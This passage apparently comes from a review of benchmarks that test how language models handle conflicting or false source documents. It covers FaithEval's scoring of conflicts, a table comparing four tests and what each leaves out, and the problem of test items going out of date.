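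The questions about conflicting documents have a milder version of the problem. In one question, a document calls the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi* Richard Parker and another calls it William Shakespeare. The answer "conflict" gets full marks, although a helpful assistant would say that the tiger is called Richard Parker and that one document is wrong.

A published FaithEval score may not include the counterfactual questions. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, uses only the other two groups. Newer work on faithfulness can have a similar gap. Under the standard in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), a model should answer when the passage contains enough evidence and abstain when it doesn't. But a false news article can contain plenty of evidence for its claim, so a passage can meet this standard even if its evidence is bad.

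Other tests reward the truth but cover only part of the problem.

| Test | Useful part | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Compares different kinds of source | The competing claims are equally plausible, so there is nothing to reason about |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Uses real outlets with reliability scores, and records answers before and after the claim | Every answer is a number, mostly trivia or statistics |
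| Lai and Huang | Pairs true and false passages on the same question | The passages have no named source |
| Yang and Wang | Pairs certified impossible problems with possible ones | There are no news reports or sources |

A tester could borrow from all four, but would still have to write true reports that physical reasoning seems to rule out. Metales and colleagues' experiment on copied articles came closest, because it included legitimate updates to facts the models knew. Such items also go out of date, because a model trained on news of a factoring record already knows about it. Lai and Huang suggest keeping the old questions, adding new ones as events happen, and reporting the two sets separately. A newer model may score better on the old set only because its training data covered those events.
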